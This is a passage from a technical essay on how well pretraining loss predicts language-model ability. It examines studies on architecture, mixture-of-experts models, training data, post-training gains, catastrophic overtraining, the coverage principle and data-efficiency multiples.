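More routine training settings can also affect loss and ability differently. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models that differed only in weight decay, which pulls parameters toward zero during training. The weight decay value that gave the lowest pretraining loss did not always give the best downstream results.

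### Different architectures

*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten architectures in pretraining and after transfer to other tasks, and found that the best one changed with scale. Du and colleagues cite Tay's work as evidence that architectures with the same pretraining loss can score differently after fine-tuning. *Scale Efficiently* (2021) examined Transformers that differed in depth (number of layers) and width (size of each layer). Liu and colleagues summarise this line of work as showing that a deep, narrow Transformer did better than a shallow, wide one with the same loss.

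*Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compared two models trained on the same 250 billion tokens, one with 64 layers of width 2,048 and the other with 256 layers of width 1,024. The two were about the same size, because parameters per layer grow roughly with the square of the width. The shallower, wider model had a clearly lower training loss but scored slightly worse on the tests.

Extra depth may help most with problems that take several steps, since each layer can work on the results of the one before. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) tested this with looped models, which pass text through the same layers repeatedly and so gain depth without extra parameters. Looped models had worse perplexity than the ordinary models they were compared with, but at equal perplexity they tended to do better on reasoning tasks. On tasks that depend on memorised facts, perplexity predicted scores very well.

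*On the Inductive Bias of Stacking Towards Improving Reasoning* (2024) describes a 1-billion-parameter model that started shallow and gained layers during training, with the new layers initialised from existing ones. At equal loss, it did much better than a model trained the ordinary way on mathematical word problems and on questions about a supplied passage.

### Mixture-of-experts models

In an ordinary, or dense, Transformer, every token passes through all the layers' parameters. A mixture-of-experts model replaces part of each layer with many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. A layer might have the parameters of 64 experts but do the computation of only two for each token. The model's total parameters can therefore far outnumber its active parameters, the ones that process a given token. Many leading models use this design, including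 DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

*Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) found that extra experts help memory more than reasoning. A mixture-of-experts model with 42 million active parameters memorised a phone book better than a dense model with ten times as many parameters. Adding experts helped little with finding the shortest path through an unfamiliar network, where performance depended mainly on active parameters. The paper also proved that single-layer models need a minimum width to solve some network problems, however many experts they have.

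One study trained language models on about 65 billion tokens and compared them at equal perplexity. The mixture-of-experts models did better than dense ones on factual questions and about the same on commonsense reasoning and mathematics, so models with equal loss differed in factual knowledge. The difference may not be typical in size, because the training text included practice questions from the benchmarks, which reward memorisation.

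Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, found cases where lower loss went with worse reasoning. They trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer on 125 billion tokens of web text, mathematics and scientific writing. Adding experts while keeping the number used per token fixed steadily lowered the loss on training and held-out text. Scores on TriviaQA and HellaSwag also improved, but scores on GSM8K improved up to a point and then fell. At equal training loss, models that used more experts per token did better at reasoning.

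Accuracy on the mathematics tests peaked at about 20 training tokens per total parameter, or about 6 billion parameters for a model trained on 125 billion tokens. Beyond that size, extra experts kept lowering the loss while mathematical accuracy got worse. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that this happens because reasoning needs a lot of computation per token, which extra inactive experts do not provide, and because each expert learns from less of the training text as more are added. Reinforcement learning on GSM8K problems raised scores but did not remove the pattern. A separate set of models trained mostly on code showed a similar reversal on two coding benchmarks once the number of active parameters was large.

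Jelassi and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models reason as well as denser models with the same loss, while Nakamura and colleagues found that they can reason worse. The worse reasoning appears when a model has few active parameters and many total parameters relative to its training text, so the results may differ because the studies covered different ranges. Nakamura and colleagues expect that with more training text, models could have more experts before their reasoning suffers.

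### Different training data

A loss-to-loss relation is a formula that predicts a model's loss on one text from its loss on another. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 528 models on six datasets and found that a shifted power law fits well:

$$L_1 \approx K\,(L_0 - E_0)^{\kappa} + E_1.$$

$L_0$ is a model's loss on the kind of text it trained on, and $L_1$ is its loss on another text or on the correct answers to a benchmark. $E_0$ and $E_1$ are estimates of the lowest values that $L_0$ and $L_1$ could reach with any amount of training on this data. $K$ and $\kappa$ are fitted constants.

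Suppose $E_0$ is 2, $E_1$ is 1, $K$ is 1 and $\kappa$ is 2. When the loss on the training text falls from 3.0 to 2.5, the loss on the other text falls from 2.0 to 1.25. When the training loss falls by another 0.5 to 2.0, its lowest possible value, the loss on the other text falls by only 0.25, to 1.0. Brandfonbrener and colleagues saw diminishing returns of this kind when they trained models on English web text containing little code and then tested them on code. Such a model can keep getting better at English while hardly improving at code.

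A similar formula links the losses of two models of the same size trained on the same number of tokens but on different data. It lets a developer adapt a scaling law to a new dataset with as few as eight training runs.

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 6,000 saved versions of models to find which design and training choices change the loss-to-loss curve. Changing the training data moved the curve a lot, changing the architecture or tokenizer moved it slightly, and changing the model size, context length or ordinary optimizer settings barely moved it. They conclude that two models trained on the same data to similar losses will perform similarly on downstream tasks.

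The table shows part of the evidence. It compares Llama, a Transformer, with Mamba, which replaces attention with a running summary of the earlier text. Each model has about 420 million parameters and had trained on about 8 billion tokens. Losses are in nats per token, and the benchmark losses are for the correct answers.

| Training data | Model | Loss on held-out text from the same dataset | Average benchmark loss | Loss on MMLU |
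|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 3.88 | 2.14 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 4.04 | 2.24 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 2.75 | 4.70 | 4.51 |
| The Pile | Llama | 2.75 | 4.68 | 4.46 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.17 | 4.75 | 5.04 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.17 | 4.78 | 5.33 |

The effect of data is easiest to see in two of the Mamba models, one trained on the Pile and the other on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Their losses on C4, which neither had trained on, were almost equal, at 3.70 and 3.66, yet the FineWeb-Edu model typically gave each token of a correct MMLU answer about 11 times the probability that the Pile model did. It would not necessarily answer more questions correctly, since it may have given the wrong options a higher probability too.

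### Why architecture matters in some studies and not others

The finding that architecture and optimizer settings hardly matter seems to conflict with the results for Nexus, looped models and mixtures of experts. Part of the explanation is that a difference can look small next to the effect of training data and still matter. In the table, the two FineWeb-Edu models have the same loss on their own kind of text, but their average benchmark losses differ by 0.16, compared with a gap of about 0.8 between training on FineWeb-Edu and training on the Pile. Yet 0.16 is five times the 0.032 by which Nexus lowered average benchmark loss, and that reduction came with a 3.2-point gain in accuracy. The comparison is rough because the benchmarks and model sizes were different, but an effect as large as that of Nexus could easily be missed on a plot that makes the effect of data obvious.

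Mayilvahanan and colleagues also compared a narrower range of designs. Their models included GPT, Llama and Mamba types, trained with conventional optimizers and common settings. They did not vary the number of experts or loop the layers. They acknowledge that new training methods could change the relation, and cite the model that grew deeper during training as an example. Some public models did not fit the expected curve, possibly because they used the same parameters to represent input tokens and to predict output tokens.

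The answer also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Mayilvahanan and colleagues mostly measured commonsense and knowledge, and their own models were too small to provide much evidence about multi-step problems. Models with equal loss differed most in mathematics and other reasoning tasks. Training data seems to largely determine how loss relates to ability, while architecture and optimizer cause smaller shifts that matter most in reasoning.

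### When equal loss is good evidence

Equal loss is good evidence of equal ability when two models share their training data, tokenizer, architecture and optimizer, and differ only in size or length of training. This evidence is more reliable for factual knowledge and everyday language than for reasoning. For mixture-of-experts models, the same architecture must include the same number of experts, both in total and per token, because changing either can alter reasoning ability at a given loss.

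Developers also need tests that can reveal a difference. *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026) compared two versions of a 130-million-parameter model whose losses differed by 0.017. Their average accuracy differed by only 0.3 points, and neither was consistently better across seven benchmarks. But models of this size score close to chance on several of those benchmarks, so the result is weak evidence of whether a gap of 0.017 would matter in a larger model. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) had the same problem with 150-million-parameter models, and dropped five of its ten benchmarks because they could not distinguish the models. On the other five, all seven models trained with the new methods had better average accuracy than the baseline, but the one with the lowest loss was not the most accurate.

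Comparisons between different companies' models rarely meet these conditions, and comparisons across several years of one company's models may not either. For example, Mowshowitz attributes almost all the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 to post-training and reasoning. This assumes that the two base models, which had similar losses, also had similar abilities. If OpenAI changed its training data or architecture, GPT-5.2's base model could have been better at reasoning than GPT-4's even before post-training.

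## Does a lower loss carry over to the finished model?

Hardly anyone uses a base model directly. The models people use have gone through post-training, and many of them write out long reasoning before they answer. A lower pretraining loss helps users only if the advantage remains after these later stages.

### Gains that pretraining loss cannot register

Developers measure pretraining loss before reinforcement learning starts, so it does not reflect later improvements. Measuring the loss again on the finished model would not help much, because post-training shifts a model's predictions away from the text it was first trained on. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports that small models fine-tuned on mathematics, code and question answering generally became worse at predicting ordinary web text. A developer who tracked only their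 loss on web text would think the models were getting worse while they learned their new tasks.

Loss also does not measure what a model gains by reasoning before it answers, because the model cannot write out any reasoning before it predicts the next token. Suppose a held-out document contains a problem that takes five steps to solve, followed directly by the answer. Without working through the steps, the model might give the right answer a probability of 0.2, for a loss of 1.6 nats. If it writes out the steps and gets each one right 90% of the time, it solves the problem 59% of the time. Reinforcement learning might then raise the reliability of each step to 98% and the success rate to 90%, but the base model's loss on the answer would still be 1.6 nats.

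Users can also get better results by letting a model reason for longer, or by taking several attempts and keeping the best. Neither method changes the model's parameters, so its loss stays the same.

### Equal losses, unequal scores

Kaplan's first objection to a limit based on loss is that it would miss such gains. To show how large they are, Kaplan compared models' losses with their scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The figures below are Kaplan's, as reported by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Only losses from the same company are comparable.

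| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o answers without a long chain of thought, while o1 and o3 are early OpenAI reasoning models. From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose 22 points but the loss barely changed. Epoch AI found that the best score on its own index has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 22 points is roughly a year and a half of progress. Among non-reasoning models, the rise was only 6 points a year.

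Anthropic has an interest in this argument and calculated the scores itself, but Epoch AI's public figures are similar. Epoch AI scores o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1, a gap of 4.4 points instead of Anthropic's 6.5.

The losses of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 are so close that OpenAI may have built all three from the same base model, or nearly the same one. If so, almost all of the 22 points came from post-training and from reasoning at the time of use. If the base models differed, some of the gain could have come from pretraining changes that did not lower the loss on code. Either way, someone who knew only the losses would have expected the three models to be about equally able.

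GPT-4.5 is a more awkward case for loss, because loss ranks it and o3 in the wrong order. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.026 lower than o3's, which means that it would typically give the actual code of a 100-token function about 13 times the probability that o3's base model would. But GPT-4.5 scores 12 points lower, so a limit on loss would stop it before the more capable o3.

However, GPT-4.5 also scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, and neither is a reasoning model. Better pretraining apparently carried over when the later stages were of roughly the same kind. This fits Pachocki's view that post-training draws out ability that pretraining supplies. o3 could have been ahead because OpenAI had drawn out much more from a weaker base model. Kaplan takes a position between the two. Faisal reports that he thinks a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most.

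Kaplan's figures for 2026 seem to support loss as a measure of progress much more strongly. The table orders seven Claude models by loss, four of them released and three that Anthropic has kept internal.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
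| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The correlation between loss and score across these seven models is −0.95, and a loss 0.01 lower goes with a score about 5.6 points higher. But the August internal model scored slightly lower than Opus 5.5 despite its lower loss, and Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points higher than Fable 5 although its loss was only 0.002 lower.

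This correlation does not establish that a lower loss carries over to the finished model, because Anthropic's post-training was presumably improving during the same months. If both stages improve over time, loss and score will be correlated even if post-training produces much of the gain. Separating the two effects requires comparing models that came out at about the same time but differ in loss, and models that have similar losses but came out at different times.

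### Ivanov's regression

Open-weight models provide that variety. Ivanov took every open reasoning model with a known base model and a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, apart from DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for the available machine. That left 19 models with between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters, which came out between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov then fitted a linear formula,

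$$\text{ECI} \approx c - aL + bt,$$

where $L$ is the loss of the base model, corrected for differences between tokenizers, and $t$ is the release date of the finished model in years. The constant $b$ is the quantity of interest. It estimates how much higher a model scores than one that came out a year earlier with the same base-model loss.

Ivanov estimates $b$ at 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. For comparison, Ivanov applied Epoch AI's method for measuring the frontier to open reasoning models alone, and found that their best scores rose by 13.3 points a year. The 52% in the post's title is 6.9 divided by 13.3.

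The formula fits well, with loss and release date together accounting for 90% of the variation in the scores (R² = 0.90). Ivanov measured loss on nine datasets, all newer than any of the models' training data. Toby Ord had objected that OpenAI's curve might exaggerate progress because newer models train more heavily on code. Ivanov's estimate was about the same on code as on other text, which suggests that the problem is small, at least among open models. Restricting the analysis to one developer's models changed the estimate more, but the margin of error still included 52%.

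At the open frontier, about half of the yearly gain comes at fixed loss, and falling loss is the obvious explanation for the rest. So better pretraining does seem to carry over to finished reasoning models. But models with the same loss improve by about 7 points a year, roughly the gap between o1 and o3, so a loss threshold chosen in one year would permit a noticeably stronger model the next. Ivanov concludes that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result holds for closed models.

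The 6.9 points reflect more than post-training, because the release date captures everything apart from loss that changed over those 18 months. That includes better reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, but also improvements to base models that loss does not reflect and any training on material that resembles the benchmarks. The split between loss and date is also uncertain with only 19 models, as the wide interval shows.

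The estimate might be wrong for the leading companies. All 19 models in the sample are reasoning models, so it leaves out the gain from introducing reasoning. Between GPT-4o and o1, that change added 15.5 points at equal loss, more than two years of gains at Ivanov's rate. Progress was also fast from o1 to o3, which took only four months. Epoch AI's scores rose at a rate of about 13 points a year over that period, nearly twice Ivanov's figure, with almost no change in loss. But two models from a period when reasoning training was new are weak evidence about the rate today.

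The share could also be smaller at the frontier now. Losses at OpenAI and Anthropic have fallen quickly in 2026, so better base models may account for more of their recent progress than they did in 2025. Ivanov is least confident about what would happen if companies agreed to cap perplexity. Developers would then put all the effort they now divide between pre-training and post-training into post-training, and the behaviour of open developers from 2025 to 2026 doesn't show how fast they would then progress.

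### When more pretraining gives a worse finished model

Springer and colleagues found that a better base model sometimes leads to a worse finished model, even when the post-training is the same. This should never happen if loss gives a lower bound on ability.

Springer and colleagues studied OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters and published versions from many points in pretraining. The base model kept improving on every benchmark until pretraining ended at 3 trillion tokens. They then fine-tuned the saved versions on Anthropic-HH, a public set of conversations for training assistants. After fine-tuning, the version from 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the one from 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2% lower on several standard benchmarks. Its overall performance matched that of a version with half as much pretraining. The researchers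 had searched for the best learning rate for each version, so a poor choice of rate for the later one does not explain the result.

They call this catastrophic overtraining, and it affects some abilities more than others. When they trained the same versions to answer questions about images, those with more pretraining did better on that task but forgot more of what they had learned earlier. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense, they forgot so much that they ended up scoring lower than versions with less pretraining.

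They propose that this happens because of progressive sensitivity, meaning that a change of a given size to the parameters does more damage the longer the model has trained. To test this, they trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on between 4 billion and 128 billion tokens of web text, then added random noise to the parameters. With more pretraining, the perplexity of the models without noise fell steadily, but the same amount of noise did steadily more damage. Perplexity after the noise therefore fell at first and then rose, and the rise began earlier when they added more noise. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern.

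A simple case shows why this can happen. Springer and colleagues analysed a two-layer linear network, which learns the patterns in its data one at a time, beginning with the strongest. When it learns a pattern of strength $\sigma$, the change in its loss after noise satisfies

$$\Delta \ge 2d\gamma^2\sigma - \sigma^2,$$

where $d$ is the width of the network and $\gamma$ is the size of the noise. The second term is the benefit of knowing the pattern. The first is a cost, because the noise now disturbs one more thing that the network's output depends on.

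If $2d\gamma^2$ is 0.5 and the bound is exact, learning a pattern of strength 1 lowers the noisy network's loss by 0.5, but learning a pattern of strength 0.3 raises it by 0.06. Both steps lower the base model's loss. Late in training only weak patterns are left to learn, so every further step improves the base model and makes the noisy network worse.

Developers can limit the damage by fine-tuning at a lower learning rate, which changes the parameters less. But a model that changes less learns less of the new task. Whether longer pretraining hurts depends on how quickly the best learning rate for fine-tuning falls as pretraining goes on. If that rate falls quickly, both the new task and the old knowledge keep improving. If it falls slowly, the model may do better on the new task but lose more of its old knowledge. If it stays constant, both eventually get worse.

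It is unclear how much of this applies to frontier models. OLMo-1B showed the problem beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens, an extreme ratio of 2,500 tokens per parameter. OLMo-7B did not show it at up to 3 trillion tokens, about 430 per parameter. If the problem depends on this ratio, which these experiments do not establish, a 7-billion-parameter model would start to show it at around 17.5 trillion tokens. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, so small commercial models may come close to that point. The largest models are trained on far fewer tokens per parameter.

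The evidence has two other weaknesses. First, the saved versions of OLMo-1B came from one run whose learning rate declined over time, so they differed in more than the amount of text they had seen. The experiments with tiny models removed that difference but are far from commercial practice. Second, Springer and colleagues left reinforcement learning to future work, although Kaplan's comparisons are mostly about its effects.

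Liu and colleagues found that training for longer after the loss had stopped falling made models' internal representations more useful. This may seem to contradict the result from Springer and colleagues, who reply that the loss rarely stops falling when models train on web text. In Springer and colleagues' experiments, the base model was still improving when its finished version started to get worse.

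### Choosing between base models of the same size

A company with several candidate base models would like to know which will be best after fine-tuning without having to fine-tune them all. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) tested whether perplexity can predict this. They compared 50 variants of a 1-billion-parameter model that differed in their pretraining, for example in the data or the training objective (the prediction task the model practises). They fine-tuned the variants on a range of tasks, and the problem was to predict which of two variants would do better after fine-tuning. Fifty variants make 1,225 such pairs.

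Perplexity was a misleading guide to how models would perform after fine-tuning. Zeng and colleagues developed other measures from the pretraining stage that cut the rate of wrong predictions by more than half. So the base models contained information about how they would respond to fine-tuning, much of which perplexity did not capture.

This is compatible with the strong correlations between loss and ability that studies find across models of many sizes, because loss varies much less among models of the same size.

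Perplexity was probably a worse guide here than it would be in most companies, because the models were trained on different objectives. A model trained to fill gaps in the middle of a text has had less training in predicting the next token, so its perplexity may be high even if it has learned as much about language. A company choosing between candidates all trained on next-token prediction would avoid this problem, but the differences between them could still be small.

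These results may not carry over to reinforcement learning, which can strengthen a good answer only if the model produces it at least once during training.

### The coverage principle

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coverage Principle* that the most useful property of a base model is coverage, which means giving a reasonable probability to good answers even if the model usually produces something else. A model with a higher loss can have better coverage than one with a lower loss.

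Consider two made-up models and a large set of prompts, each with one right answer. Model A gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on 90% of the prompts. On the other 10% it gives the right answer a probability of only about two in a billion. Model B gives the right answer a probability of 0.05 on every prompt. Model A's average loss on a whole answer is

$$0.9 \times 0.105 + 0.1 \times 20 = 2.1 \text{ nats},$$

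and model B's is $-\ln 0.05$, or 3.0 nats. Judged by loss, A is clearly better, and on a single attempt it is better by a wide margin.

In a method called best-of-N, each model makes $N$ attempts at every prompt, and a program checks whether any answer is right. If the model's probability of success on a prompt is $p$, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is $1-(1-p)^N$.

| Attempts per prompt | Model A solves | Model B solves |
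|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 5% |
| 10 | 90% | 40% |
| 45 | 90% | 90% |
| 100 | 90% | 99.4% |

Extra attempts help A very little, because it already solves some prompts and has practically no chance on the rest, but they help B on every prompt. Beyond 45 attempts, B solves more prompts than A, even though B has the higher loss.

The same difference should matter in reinforcement learning. Suppose training samples 16 answers to each prompt and strengthens those that earn a reward. Model B has a 56% chance of producing at least one right answer, so on most prompts it has a success to learn from. On the prompts that A cannot solve, its chance is about 3 in 100 million, so training almost never has a right answer to strengthen. Learning on other prompts might still help A with these, so the argument is not conclusive. Chen and colleagues proved that good coverage is both necessary and sufficient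 for best-of-N to work. For reinforcement learning, they say only that researchers think some form of coverage is necessary, and they cite earlier studies in which best-of-N results strongly indicated how well a model would do after it.

Their formal measure is the coverage profile,

$$\text{Cov}_N = \Pr\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat{\pi}(y \mid x)} \ge N\right].$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ in the pretraining data, and $\hat{\pi}(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives it. The profile is the share of answers in the data that the model makes at least $N$ times less likely than the data do, so lower is better. In the example, the data always give the right answer, so the ratio $\pi(y \mid x)/\hat{\pi}(y \mid x)$ is 1 divided by the model's probability. For 10 attempts, the profile is 10% for model A and 100% for model B. For 100 attempts, it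 is still 10% for A but zero for B.

Loss and coverage both describe how far the model's probabilities fall short of the data's. The part of the loss above the floor is the average logarithm of the ratio of the data's probability to the model's, while the coverage profile measures how often that ratio exceeds a limit. The average can be high because of a few very large shortfalls or a moderate shortfall everywhere, but only the very large ones matter to someone who can make many attempts.

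A low loss does guarantee some coverage. Chen and colleagues proved that

$$\text{Cov}_N \le \frac{D_{\text{KL}}}{\ln(N/e)},$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the loss above the floor, added up over the whole answer. But the guarantee is loose. For 100 attempts in the example, it promises that A will miss no more than 58% of the answers and B no more than 83%. The true figures are 10% and zero, in the opposite order.

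The guarantee becomes useless for long answers. If a model's loss is 0.01 nats per token above the floor, the total excess is 1 nat for an answer of 100 tokens and 100 nats for one of 10,000 tokens, a plausible length for a reasoning model. The number of attempts the formula gives grows exponentially with this total. For solving half the prompts, it gives about 7 attempts with the short answer and an 87-digit number with the long one.

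Models do much better than that in practice. When Chen and colleagues trained models on a reasoning task about graphs (networks of points and links), the total loss above the floor grew in proportion to problem length, but coverage did not get worse. They proved that next-token prediction improves coverage faster than it improves loss.

A model's loss can differ from its ability, as a small example shows. Suppose one answer in a thousand is of an unusual kind, and none of the 500 training examples contains one. The model that fits those examples best gives the unusual answer a probability of zero. Its expected loss is then infinite, because $-\ln 0$ is infinite, even though the answers it can never give make up only one in a thousand.

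Chen and colleagues are rather favourable to next-token prediction for training models, but less so to using loss to choose between them. In their graph experiments, the loss above the floor kept falling while coverage sometimes got worse. With few attempts per problem, both measures predicted success about equally well. With many attempts, coverage was the better predictor, and the saved version with the lowest loss was not the best one to use. Chen and colleagues also designed a tournament that compares saved versions against each other and favours good coverage, and it chose a version that solved more problems.

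The theory assumes that the pretraining data contain good answers at a reasonable rate. If 10% of the answers in the data are right, a model that covers the data well will also cover the right answers, with ten times the error. If almost none are right, as might happen with an unsolved research problem, covering the data well does little to guarantee that the model covers the right answers.

Coverage is also harder to measure than loss. Nobody knows the true probability of an answer in the pretraining data, so the profile can't be calculated exactly. A developer can sample many answers and check them, but only on tasks with a reliable checker, and detecting a success rate of one in a million takes millions of samples. If each prompt comes with a known right answer, the developer can read off the probability that the model gives that answer without sampling. They can then find the share of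 prompts on which this probability falls below 1 in 100, instead of averaging the logarithms. That share would be 10% for model A and zero for model B. This measure would still underrate a model that reaches right answers by writing different solutions from the reference, or by reasoning first.

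## Data and compute efficiency at a fixed loss

Researchers use efficiency multiples, the savings in text or compute at a given loss, to compare training methods and to estimate how much methods have improved over a decade. Models with different architectures, optimizers or training data can differ in ability at the same loss, so a method that saves text or compute at a given loss may not save any at a given level of ability. The size of the multiple also depends on choices that headlines usually leave out.

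### Calculating a multiple

*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) measures data efficiency against a reference method. Researchers train models with the reference method on several amounts of text and fit a scaling law to the losses. They then train a model with the new method and use the fitted curve to find how much text the reference method would need to match its loss. Dividing that amount by the text the new method used gives the data efficiency multiple. The same steps work for compute.

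If the two methods' curves have the same floor and exponent, the multiple is the same at every target. Otherwise it changes with the target. Suppose the old method's loss is $2 + 2/C^{0.1}$ and the new method's is $2 + 2/C^{0.125}$, where $C$ is compute in some convenient unit.

| Target loss | Compute, old method | Compute, new method | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 1,024 | 256 | 4 |
| 2.50 | 1.05 million | 65,536 | 16 |
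| 2.25 | 1.07 billion | 16.8 million | 64 |

Someone could truthfully call the new method either 4 or 64 times as efficient as the old one. The multiple is infinite if the target loss is one the old method would never reach.

### Stretching a fixed supply of text

Scaling researchers have mostly assumed an unlimited supply of fresh text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that web text grows by about 3% a year, while the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold each year. They asked how low the loss could go if text were scarce and compute were unlimited.

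The obvious approach is to train on the same text several times. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff and colleagues fitted a scaling law in which every further pass lowers the loss a little. According to Kim and colleagues, Muennighoff's team acknowledged that real losses eventually rise again, and left out most of the runs in which this happened. Losses rise because models overfit, memorising details of their training text that don't recur elsewhere.

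Kim and colleagues limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text. With standard methods, too many passes over the data raised the loss, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss they could get was 3.75.

They then raised the weight decay, to more than 30 times its usual value for the largest models. This is a form of regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training text too closely. Larger models now always did better, and the losses followed

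$$L = \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}} + 3.43,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in billions. At 1.4 billion parameters the formula gives about 3.47, so making the model bigger still would gain very little.

Ensembles, which average the predictions of several models trained separately on the same text, did better. Three models with 300 million parameters each were enough to reach a loss below 3.43. One theory is that a single model tends to learn just one of several useful features in the data, and different models learn different ones. Kim and colleagues estimate that the loss would fall to 3.17 with an unlimited number of models of unlimited size.

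| Method | Data multiple | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One regularised model, 1.4 billion parameters | 2.09 | Trained |
| One regularised model, unlimited parameters | 2.29 | Extrapolated |
| Five models, 1.4 billion parameters each | 3.75 | Trained |
| Unlimited models, unlimited parameters | 5.17 | Extrapolated twice |

The paper's headline multiple is 5.17, but the largest that anyone had achieved with a trained model was 3.75. The last row comes from fitting one curve to the number of models and a second curve to the limits of the first. This method may be less fragile than it sounds. Using the reported exponents, I find that an error of 0.02 in the final loss would change the multiple by less than 0.4.

 

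These savings in text require a great deal of computation. Compute-efficient training uses about 20 tokens per parameter, so 200 million tokens would suit a model of about 10 million parameters, while the five-model ensemble has 7 billion. Distillation, in which a student model trains partly on text generated by a teacher model, reduces the computation needed to run the final model. A single 300-million-parameter student kept 83% of the gain from an ensemble of eight models its own size. Even a teacher no larger than its student helped, as long as the student also trained on the original text.

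Kim and colleagues' best ensemble also beat the best unregularised model by an average of 9% on three question-answering benchmarks. They chose their methods by loss alone and ran the benchmarks only at the end, so they could not have tuned the methods to the benchmarks.

They also report a larger multiple, 17.5, from training Llama 3.2 3B further on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics benchmarks, against 39.2% for one model trained on the full 73 billion. But the 73-billion-token model used an earlier team's settings. On 4 billion tokens, reducing the batch size alone from those settings raised the average from 30.6% to 34.5%. A better-tuned run on the full text would probably have scored higher, so part of the 17.5 reflects a weak baseline.

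Two later papers support using loss to compare ways of getting more out of limited text. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that task results followed a single curve against held-out loss, across models of several sizes trained with several such methods. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that the batch size with the lowest loss mostly also gave the best task results, although the task results were much noisier. The models in both papers were fairly small.

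### Learning from as much text as a child hears

Children learn to speak from far less language than any commercial model needs. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, cite an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12. They rounded the upper figure to 100 million words and made it the training limit for a contest first held in 2023. A smaller track allows 10 million. Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, kept both limits for the fourth contest and added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

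BabyLM fixes the amount of training text rather than the loss, and scores models on tasks that mostly test grammar and language understanding. The 2023 winners outscored models trained on trillions of words, including Llama 2, on these tasks, but that doesn't mean they could replace Llama 2. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, considered replacing the fine-tuning in some tests with zero-shot prompting, which gives a model the task without worked examples. They kept the fine-tuning because they concluded that models trained on so little text cannot reliably pick up a task from the prompt.

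A model limited to 100 million words still learns under different conditions from a child. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, object that most of the models they reviewed made between 3 and 10 passes over their text, whereas a child hears each sentence once. Warstadt and colleagues had defended repetition on the grounds that people replay some experiences in memory. The organisers of the third contest capped total exposure at ten times the word limit, partly because more passes had improved scores in 2024 and favoured teams with more computing power.

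The comparison is also unfair to the models because a word count leaves out what children learn from sight, touch and the results of their own actions. A parent who says "cup" may also point at a cup, look at it and hand it over. So the gap of a thousandfold or more in words does not show that children learn a thousand times as much from the same data. Adding pictures hasn't yet helped models much. No entry in the 2024 contest's image-and-text track beat the organisers' baseline.

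### Text that another model wrote

A word limit covers the text a model trains on, but not the resources used to produce that text. Bazin and colleagues note that the 2024 winner trained on equal parts of the BabyLM corpus, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia, a collection of synthetic text. The language model that generated Cosmopedia had trained on far more text than a child hears. If such a model explains a fact clearly and often, a student model trained on that text can learn the fact from a few thousand words and appear very data-efficient.

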